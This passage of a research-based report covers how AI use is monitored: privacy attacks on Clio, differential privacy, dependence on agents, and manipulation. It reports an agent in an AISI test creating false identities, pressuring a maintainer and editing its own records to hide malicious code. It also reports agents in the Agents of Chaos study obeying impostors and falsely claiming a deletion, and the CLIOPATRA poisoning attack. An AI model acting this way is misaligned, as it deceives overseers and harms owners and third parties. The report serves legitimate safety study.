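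More seriously, an attacker can fill a group with fake conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of Clio and invented patients. The attacker knew a patient's age, sex and some symptoms, and added fake conversations designed to land in the same group as the patient's real one. The group then met the minimum size even though it contained only one genuine user. The fake conversations also manipulated the models that write the summaries into revealing the patient's disease.

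Annamalai and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in up to 65% of cases against a version of Clio built on Qwen models. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it recovered the disease for 26% of patients when Clio analysed 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The attacker guessed only when the published description contained an answer, and with Claude models those guesses were always right. Even the 2% is a breach of privacy for the patients concerned, but the attack gets harder as the data grow.

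Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because each study uses a random sample and the company does not disclose the dates a study covers until afterwards. A rough calculation supports this for large studies. If a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations, or one in 400, an attacker would have to plant nearly 20,000 fake conversations to get 49 into the sample. Even then, the patient's conversation would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included.

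The protection weakens if the study covers a narrow population, such as users in one small country or one profession, but those are the studies most likely to reveal a local weakness. Annamalai and colleagues also point out that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

Anthropic commissioned an independent test in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the groups it planned to publish. They failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source program, and Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The test is reassuring about that set of results, but it didn't include planting conversations. It also didn't cover Anthropic's internal use of the system or the security of the stored text, so it has no bearing on theft or government demands.

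### Adding noise

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a minimum group size. Suppose 12 people in a small town used an agent to prepare for bankruptcy. If the provider reports the exact number, a neighbour who already knows about 11 of them and suspects that Anna is the twelfth can confirm it.

The provider can instead add random noise to the count before publishing it. It publishes the true count with probability 1/3, one more or one fewer with probability 1/6 each, two more or two fewer with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at every step.

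Suppose the published number is 12. If Anna is in the data, the noise was zero, which had a probability of 1/3. If she isn't, the true count was 11 and the noise was +1, which had a probability of 1/6. A published 12 is therefore twice as likely if Anna is in the data. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance that she was bankrupt should raise that estimate to 67%. If the published number were 11 instead, the estimate should fall to 33%. No published number can shift the odds by more than a factor of two.

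In general, a method is differentially private if removing any one person from the data changes the probability of every possible result by at most a factor of e^ε. In the example, e^ε is 2, so ε is about 0.69. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. The noise here typically changes the count by about two, which is a serious error in a count of 12 but negligible in a count of 12,000.

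The guarantee weakens with each new release. If the provider publishes a new count every week for ten weeks, the neighbour's odds could shift by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Regular monitoring therefore needs more noise in each release, or fewer releases. The provider must also count people rather than conversations, because someone who used the agent thirty times could otherwise change the total by thirty.

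Tamkin and colleagues didn't use differential privacy because it is difficult to apply to written descriptions. *Urania* (2025) proposes getting around this by having a language model extract keywords from each conversation. Differentially private methods then group the conversations, select which keywords to release and count them. The privacy guarantee avoids the weakness that the attack on Clio exploited, because it doesn't depend on a model obeying an instruction to omit private details.

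No differentially private method can reliably report something that only one or two people do, because the result has to look much the same with or without them. This makes it harder to spot trouble early. A new kind of fraud may start with a handful of users, and the noise that protects individual users' privacy would hide them too.

### Deleting the text sooner

Noise and thresholds protect the data a provider publishes, but deleting users' conversations is the more relevant protection against theft and court orders. A provider could analyze the conversations within 30 days, then delete them and keep only the totals.

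This works well for questions the provider has already thought of. If researchers realise in 2028 that they should have tracked something in 2026, the totals may not contain it. Deletion also makes failures harder to investigate. OpenAI found its agent's visit to the Medicare portal in test records that were nearly eight weeks old, and a 30-day limit would have erased them. But those records came from the company's own tests, so it could keep them longer without also keeping customers' conversations longer.

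Providers may have a commercial incentive to keep conversations longer, because they also want them for training. Field reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that Anthropic was extending its retention period to five years for users who didn't opt out of having their data used for training.

### Letting outside researchers in

Even with all these protections, a provider can still be the only one who knows what its users do. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026), the researcher Anka Reuel says of the companies' usage reporting that "there is no independent source to corroborate it".

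Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes an attempt to let outside researchers study Claude's use. METR and teams at Stanford and Oxford each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis and gave them the resulting groups and counts. It could object to what they wrote only on grounds of privacy, misuse, accuracy or its own confidential information, and they were free to publish findings that embarrassed it. The Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential tasks in more than half of conversations, more than earlier research had suggested.

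The researchers chose their own questions and drew their own conclusions, but they relied on Anthropic for their evidence. Anthropic chose partners it already knew, drew the samples, and removed or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, telling the researchers why. Claude assigned the labels, and nobody could read the conversations to check them. The researchers first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude. The arrangement answers part of Reuel's complaint by making it harder for a provider to hide something, but outsiders still can't prove that the sample was fair.

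Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and expensive. The partnerships began in February, and two of the three groups had not finished by August. The studies also excluded business accounts and companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, so the bank's agent could not have appeared in any of them.

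## How can growing dependence on AI agents be noticed early?

Usage data can show that people are handing more work to agents, but heavy use alone doesn't mean that people depend on them. An accountant may use a spreadsheet all day and still be able to check a total by hand. Dependence becomes apparent when the system fails or is no longer available, and it takes at least three forms.

A person is emotionally dependent if they need the system for comfort or company and suffer without it. Loss of skill means someone can no longer do a task unaided, or never learned to. An organisation is operationally dependent if its work stops when the agent does. A bank can be operationally dependent even if every officer is still an expert, because it may have too few officers left, or only the agent's account may have permission to use the sanctions search.

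| Kind of dependence | What to measure | A possible early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Distress when the system is unavailable, and contact with other people | The same users grow more distressed at each interruption and see their friends less |
| Loss of skill | Performance on the same task without the system | Unaided results fall while assisted results hold steady |
| Operational | Work completed without the system, and the time needed to catch up | A team gets less done in each successive test without its agents |

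### Reliance or dependence?

To tell useful reliance from dependence, one can ask what happens when the system is withdrawn, and what happens when it is wrong.

Suppose an officer caught 80 of 100 forged documents before the bank had an agent, and catches 95 with the agent's help. If the officer still catches 80 when the agent is off, the bank relies on the agent and benefits from it. If the officer now catches only 60, turning off the agent means missing 35 more forgeries, 20 of which the officer could have caught before the bank had the agent.

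Let U₀ be an officer's unaided performance before the agent arrived, U₁ their unaided performance now, and A their performance with the agent. Withdrawing the agent would immediately lower performance by A − U₁, while the officer's loss of ability is U₀ − U₁. A − U₁ is a poor warning sign by itself because it rises whenever the agent improves, even if the officer's own ability hasn't changed. A bank that tracks only A will see 95 in both cases. A recruit who has always worked with the agent has no U₀, so the bank would have to compare them with people who learned the work without it.

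An officer can also keep a skill but stop using it. The bank could test for this by inserting a few cases in which the agent has approved an obvious forgery and counting how many the officer stops. A test of unaided skill would miss the problem in an officer who catches 80 forgeries alone but accepts most of those the agent has approved.

### Emotional dependence

OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until it began working with the MIT Media Lab in autumn 2024, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The collaboration produced a trial and an analysis of real use.

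In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in which they asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. A questionnaire scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5, based on distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. After a week the average score was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale.

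People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end of the trial, and they socialised less. Voice users were slightly less dependent than text users who spent the same time, but the benefits of voice faded with heavy use. The link with time is more worrying but less certain, because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's earlier scores, but people who were becoming lonely for other reasons may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all makes people more dependent or less sociable.

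In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies. They compared a random sample of ChatGPT voice mode users with people who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content.

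This makes averages a bad early indicator. If 1% of the people in the trial had gone from 1.45 to the maximum score of 5, the average would have risen by less than 0.04. A provider that wants early warning should track its heaviest users separately. It should also track the same people over time, because otherwise a change in who uses the product can look like a change in how users feel.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. With more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people, as the newsletter Platformer calculated.

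OpenAI acknowledges that small errors matter a lot when it measures something this rare. It also warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with this one because it keeps changing its methods. If the figure doubled next year, either the users or the classifier could have changed. OpenAI could separate the two effects by running the new classifier on an old sample of conversations, but it would have to keep that sample, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

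Surveys produce much larger numbers because they measure something broader. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,028 people, chosen to match the UK population. A third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users may be no worse off. Florence Enock, who led a separate survey for the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, says researchers still need to find out when such use complements people's existing support and when it risks replacing important relationships.

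AISI also studied a Reddit community of about 2.5 million people devoted to CharacterAI, a service for talking to invented characters. During an outage on June 10, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual 33 an hour. Many people described anxiety, low mood or restlessness, and some said they were sleeping badly or neglecting responsibilities.

The surge is weak evidence of dependence, because people complain online when almost any popular service fails. Around 1,000 posts an hour is also only one for every 2,500 members of the community. The descriptions of withdrawal are stronger evidence, although they come from people who chose to post. Researchers could learn more by asking a random sample of users the same questions during an outage and again a week later.

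### Handing over decisions

Someone can depend on an assistant's judgement without feeling attached to it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two academic groups, used Clio to look for such dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to avoid one of these problems. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered on this definition.

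A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In one form, a user's beliefs become distorted, as when Claude confirms a delusion. In another, the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, and in a third, the user hands over decisions that depend on their own values, such as whether to end a relationship and what to write. Claude rated each form from none to severe. The most common severe form was distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

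Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three forms, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Some users asked the AI for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them. A few later wrote that they regretted sending a message because it didn't sound like them.

The study also rated reliance by how well the person seemed to function without AI. People at the mild level check with it habitually or feel uncomfortable without it, but still cope. At the moderate level, they have difficulty functioning and become distressed when it is unavailable, and at the severe level they can't get through the day without it. Movement from mild to moderate in the same person would be a useful early sign, but the study analyzed each conversation separately, so it couldn't track anyone over time.

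Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, including a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal conversations can't be the whole explanation. But users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. And as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, people may have complained about them less often, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings.

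These ratings also show why a provider can't leave detection to its users. People gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those where they had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings were lower than usual only where people had acted against their values or judgement, which they often regretted. Satisfaction may therefore rise when the assistant is wrong about the facts, so a provider can't rely on it as a warning.

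The labels are less precise than they may seem. More than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues say the rates shouldn't be taken as precise.

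### Loss of skill among experts

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors at four Polish clinics performed without the tool after they had got used to it.

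The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

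The main alternative explanation is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, which gave the clinics room for other patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study's categories rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have been healthier in ways the records didn't capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

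The results on days with AI give some support to this explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the 28.4% from before AI arrived. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the patients were similar and the doctors had lost no skill, the rate with AI should have been around 36%. Even if a loss of skill had lowered detection by 6 points, it should have been around 30%. A healthier group of patients would lower the rate on days with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already weakened the skills of the unaided doctors in those trials.

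*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera. If they hurried, they would have found less even if they had lost no skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

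Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are also unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. That would still harm patients, but a clinic could probably reverse it faster than a loss of knowledge.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* used a stronger design, in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, the rates before and after AI use did not differ significantly, so the study found neither lasting harm nor lasting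 learning in this group.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its rooms. Its researchers have since reported no evidence of deskilling. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls current studies inconsistent. The Polish result is therefore a good reason to measure unaided performance elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

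### People who never learn the skill

Newcomers may be at greater risk of dependence than experts. They can produce good work with AI from their first day, and the work doesn't show whether they could have done it alone.

Usage data from AI companies shows people applying skills they already have (the stock), but reveals much less about whether the next generation is acquiring them (the formation). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock-formation gap". Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper argues that if AI were eroding learning on a large scale, current instruments would have trouble detecting it, though it doesn't claim that this is already happening.

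One such experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), used logic puzzles. Participants solved some unaided, then some with AI help available on request, then a final set unaided. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help was easier to get. Since participants chose whether to ask, some of those who did may have found the puzzles harder to begin with. Employers can still use the finding about ease of access, because they control how easy help is to get. A bank, for example, could require trainees to record their own answer before they see the agent's.

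In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce restrictions on AI, so two people with equally good results may differ greatly in skill. Yao matched the users to the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds letting in people who used AI alongside practice and keeping out those who used it instead of practice.

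Regular tests without AI could also reveal growing dependence in other occupations. The early sign would be new recruits taking longer than earlier ones to reach the same standard unaided. A bank would have to start testing before it adopts its agent, because it can't collect baseline results afterwards.

### Does evidence about chatbots apply to agents?

None of these studies was designed to measure dependence on AI agents. The findings on emotional dependence and disempowerment come from studies of chat assistants. The colonoscopy tools only mark images, and participants in the puzzle experiment could request simulated help. Some of Yao's programmers may have used coding agents, but the study covers generative AI in general. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code, an agent, run with fewer approvals, but this finding describes how people supervise the agent, not how they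 would manage without it.

It seems reasonable to infer that relying on agents also weakens skill. A doctor with an AI tool still guides the camera and looks at the screen, and so keeps practising most of the task, while an officer whose agent opens ordinary accounts may not practise at all. The size of the effect can't be inferred from the doctors' results, because opening accounts and finding adenomas are different skills that may fade at different rates. Officers may also no longer need some of the skills they lose, and they may become better at supervising agents.

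The inference is much weaker for emotional dependence. An agent that files expense claims gives its user little to become attached to, so OpenAI's 0.15% figure can't be used to estimate how many office workers would become attached to theirs. The figure would be more relevant to an AI companion that also manages someone's calendar and messages.

Delegated decisions fall somewhere in between. A chatbot's user still has to copy the message and press "send", yet some people sent messages they regretted. An agent with access to the messaging account could send the message itself, which would remove the user's last chance to reconsider unless they read and approve each message first.

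### Outages and retirements

Operational dependence is harder to detect from conversations, but every outage provides some evidence of it. An outage is a natural experiment because it cuts off some organisations from the system and not others, for reasons unrelated to how dependent they are.

Suppose one provider's agents are down for four hours. Each bank that uses them processes 40 applications an hour instead of its usual 100. Similar banks that use another provider fall from 100 to 95 because it is a quiet day. The outage therefore reduced processing at each affected bank by about 60 − 5 = 55 applications an hour. If a similar outage a year later reduces processing at the same banks by 70, their operational dependence has probably grown. Where most banks rely on one provider, there may be few unaffected banks to compare with.

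AISI's study of CharacterAI used a simple version of this method. It compared one community's posts during an outage with its posts at other times, but it had no comparison community that still had service. A study of work agents could use better measures than posts, such as completed cases, errors and overtime.

A short outage understates the harm that a lasting loss of AI agents would do. People can postpone four hours of work until the evening, so the week's total may hardly change, but they could not postpone months of work this way. They can also ask colleagues who remember the old procedure, though in five years those colleagues might have retired. In one respect a short outage exaggerates the problem, since it leaves no time to hire people or switch providers. It measures how well an organisation copes with a shock, which is only part of its dependence.

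When a provider permanently retires a model, every team whose agents run on it has to switch to another. Researchers could compare those teams with teams whose models remain available, tracking errors, delays and the hours spent adapting instructions and tests. This would show how much a team depends on one particular model, but not whether it could work without AI, because a replacement is usually ready.

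Announcing retirements in advance can complicate the comparison, because well-organised teams may switch early and careless ones at the last minute. Researchers should therefore start measuring at the announcement and include every affected team, whenever it switched. Retirements could also reveal emotional dependence. In Phang and colleagues' survey, both heavy and ordinary users were sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress.

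### A day without agents

An organisation can test for dependence without waiting for an outage by switching off a team's agents for one working day and seeing what happens. At the bank, managers could pick the day at random from a two-week period, so that staff know a drill is coming but can't rearrange their work around it. A duty manager should be able to end the drill if customers might be harmed.

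During the drill, the agent could process copies of the same applications with its action tools disabled and its answers hidden from staff. The bank could then compare assisted and unassisted decisions on the same cases, avoiding the Polish study's problem of changing patients.

| What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Time until staff complete the first case | Whether logins, permissions and written procedures still work |
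| Cases completed, by type | Which work slows down and which stops |
| Errors, including missed test forgeries | Whether staff keep up speed by checking less |
| Who completed the difficult cases, and when they joined | Whether the skill rests with a few long-serving people |
| Other AI tools that staff turned to | Dependence that the official list of agents leaves out |
| Days needed to clear the backlog | How quickly the bank could repair the damage |

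The last row is the most relevant to dependence. Suppose the bank receives *a* applications per day, staff can complete *u* of them per day without agents, and the bank can complete *c* per day once its agents return. After an outage of *d* days, the backlog is *d*(*a* − *u*) applications, and the bank reduces it by *c* − *a* per day. Catching up therefore takes *d*(*a* − *u*)/(*c* − *a*) days.

If 1,000 applications arrive each day, staff can complete 300 by hand, and normal capacity is 1,100 a day, the backlog from one day without agents takes 700/100 = 7 days to clear. If staff manage only 200 in the next year's drill, it takes 8 days, and the backlog from a ten-day outage would take 80. Recovery can also slow without any loss of skill. If the bank trims its normal capacity to 1,050 to save money, each of these recovery times doubles.

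A one-day drill could overstate or understate how well staff would cope with a longer loss of the agents. Staff may make a special effort for a day that they couldn't sustain for a month. But they would probably get faster as old habits came back, and in a real emergency the bank could bring in help. A longer drill every few years would show which effect is stronger. One day a year takes up roughly 0.4% of a team's working time with agents, and it gives managers who want to keep spare staff evidence to show those who control the budget.

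The most useful comparison may be between staff who joined before their employer introduced an AI agent and those who joined after. If a bank's newer officers miss twice as many test forgeries as its older ones, the bank has a warning while the older officers are still there to train them. New officers tend to make more mistakes anyway, so the bank should compare them with how the older officers did at the same stage, if it kept those records.

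## How can manipulation by AI agents be noticed early?

Manipulation is harder to test for than lost skill, which a bank can check by switching its agent off for a day. This is because the same words may manipulate one person and inform another, and people seldom realise they are being manipulated. An agent may manipulate its own user, or agents may manipulate large numbers of other people. Outsiders may also manipulate an agent into acting against its owner.

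### Why a log of words doesn't settle the question

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines "persuasion" as any influence meant to change what someone believes or does, which includes manipulation. Another kind, rational persuasion, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and works only if they survive the person's scrutiny. On this view, even a failed attempt at manipulation does some harm because it doesn't respect the person's ability to decide. A successful attempt may cause further harm, depending on what the person does as a result.

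When a shopping assistant tells a customer that an offer is about to end, a reviewer reading the log would need the shop's own records to tell whether the deadline is real. The assistant may also have an instruction to sell the more expensive product, hidden from the customer but visible to the company that deployed it. The reviewer also can't tell from the log whether the deadline influenced the customer, who may have intended to buy all along.

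### When an agent manipulates its user

Companion apps offer artificial friends or partners, and some users become emotionally attached to them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. A goodbye is a convenient moment to monitor because the user has just said what they want, and logs often lack such a statement. In three collections of chats, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

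De Freitas and colleagues had a language model pose as a user of six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion, said goodbye and recorded the reply. Five of the apps used an emotional tactic to keep the user there in an average of 37.4% of replies, from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness service called Flourish, never used one, so a companion app can evidently work without these tactics.

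Two of the researchers classified the replies independently and agreed nearly every time, so people can recognise this kind of wording reliably. However, a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies and could leave or continue. The last column of the table covers only people who sent at least one more message, about 50 conversations per tactic.

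| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages | Reacted negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | Not measured |
| A hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 4.1% |
| A refusal to let the user go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 32.6% |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 10.9% |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 6.4% |
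| A plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 20.8% |

The hint kept people in the conversation mainly by making them curious, and enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Anger led people to send extra messages without staying much longer. About three-quarters of those who kept writing said again that they wanted to leave. These results come from a single paid session with an unfamiliar companion, so the effect on someone who has used one for a year could be larger or smaller.

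Akbulut and colleagues measured separately how often a model tries to manipulate and how often it succeeds. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investment and health. Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100. Some then talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side, while others read cards favouring one side. Afterwards everyone rated their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

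For some participants, the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics. For others, it was given only the hidden goal and told not to deceive. Another language model searched the replies in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

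Yet these two versions of the model didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions about policy or led them to act. In finance and health, the version with manipulative instructions was more effective on some measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, perhaps because people recognised them. A provider that monitors how often a model uses such tactics would therefore need to measure separately how often they work.

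Both studies tested systems that could only talk. An agent with a payment tool could complete the purchase during the same conversation, leaving the user less time to reconsider.

### When agents work on other people

An agent can also contact people who never chose to use one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how persuasive AI and unusually skilled human persuaders are in such conversations. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human.

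In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than AI. Nineteen professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI.

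In the last experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A platform could therefore look for accounts that write faster than a person can. But an operator could slow its agents down to avoid detection, and would still have any number of persuaders as good as trained debaters.

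These experiments measured persuasion, and the researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information. But much of that information could be wrong. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They did not detect any effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. People outside a paid study may also refuse to spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger.

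In July 2026, an agent tried to manipulate a real person without instructions to do so. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the agent was taking a hacking test when it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

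AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, including the attempt on the maintainer. The actions took place between July 25 and July 28, when a general security monitor flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran and acknowledges that one could have caught the behaviour sooner.

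The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to calling this "going rogue", because people had asked the system to hack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers. Both points seem right. The test is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do this, but nobody had asked for false identities.

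The two defences that worked here were AISI's monitor, which detected network traffic, and the maintainer, who judged the code. Neither relied on recognising manipulation. Messages from one false identity might look like ordinary support for a software change, so the best evidence of manipulation would be the link between the identities.

### An observatory for coordinated influence

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for such links on a much larger scale. The researchers worry about "swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. A swarm could make an unpopular opinion look widely held, and people often adjust their opinions to match what others appear to think.

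The proposed "AI Influence Observatory" would be a network of universities, non-profits and international bodies. It would set common standards for evidence, receive limited data in a form that protects users' privacy, and let approved researchers analyse it. It would also use reports from journalists, whistleblowers and civil society. An impartial body could investigate serious cross-border cases and publish its findings, which national regulators could act on.

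Schroeder and colleagues don't give the observatory a fixed list of signals. They do describe how detectors on social media platforms work, which is by finding accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. An observatory could use the same signals:

- **Timing.** If two accounts each post once a day at a random minute, they will post in the same minute about once in four years. Ten such matches in a month would be suspicious, unless both accounts belong to football fans who post whenever their team scores.
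- **Shared wording.** Unrelated people rarely write the same unusual sentence, although supporters of a real campaign may all copy its template.
- **Network structure.** A cluster of accounts may mostly repost one another, or may spread across unrelated communities and promote the same claim in each.

Swarms could weaken the first two signals by posting at irregular times and writing each message from scratch. The network is probably harder to disguise, because accounts that never support the same claim can't appear to agree. But Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. They suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms. Because detection can't prevent all manipulation, they see it as a way to make manipulation more expensive.

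These signals can be used without deciding which opinions are true. However, a real protest movement can also grow suddenly and repeat its slogans, so a detector may flag genuine citizens.

Finding a campaign also doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation that found 1% of users saw 70% of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. An observatory would need to measure effects separately, for the same reason that a provider can't judge success by counting manipulative replies.

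For now, the observatory would be preparing for a threat that has only partly arrived. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes swarms as plausible in the near future, with their full capabilities still emerging. It adds that gaps in language and training data may limit fully autonomous campaigns in Africa.

### When outsiders manipulate an agent

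An agent with access to someone's email can harm its owner if it believes the wrong person. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents their own email accounts, file storage, lasting memory and access to a group chat. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers dealt with them, sometimes normally and sometimes with the aim of making them fail. The paper presents eleven cases, which include these kinds of failure:

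| Kind of failure | What happened | What an owner could check |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying strangers | An agent gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails | Who requested each action |
| Disclosing private data | An agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, then disclosed it anyway | What information leaves the account, and who receives it |
| Accepting a false owner | An agent let an impostor delete its files and change who controlled it | Any change to permissions, confirmed through a separate channel |
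| Giving in to guilt | After a real privacy mistake, an agent made larger and larger concessions and stopped serving other people | A sudden change in what the agent does for others |
| Reporting work it hadn't done | An agent claimed to have deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox | The mailbox itself |

The last failure is a particular problem for monitoring because it makes an agent's own reports unreliable. An owner who read only the report would have thought the secret was gone.

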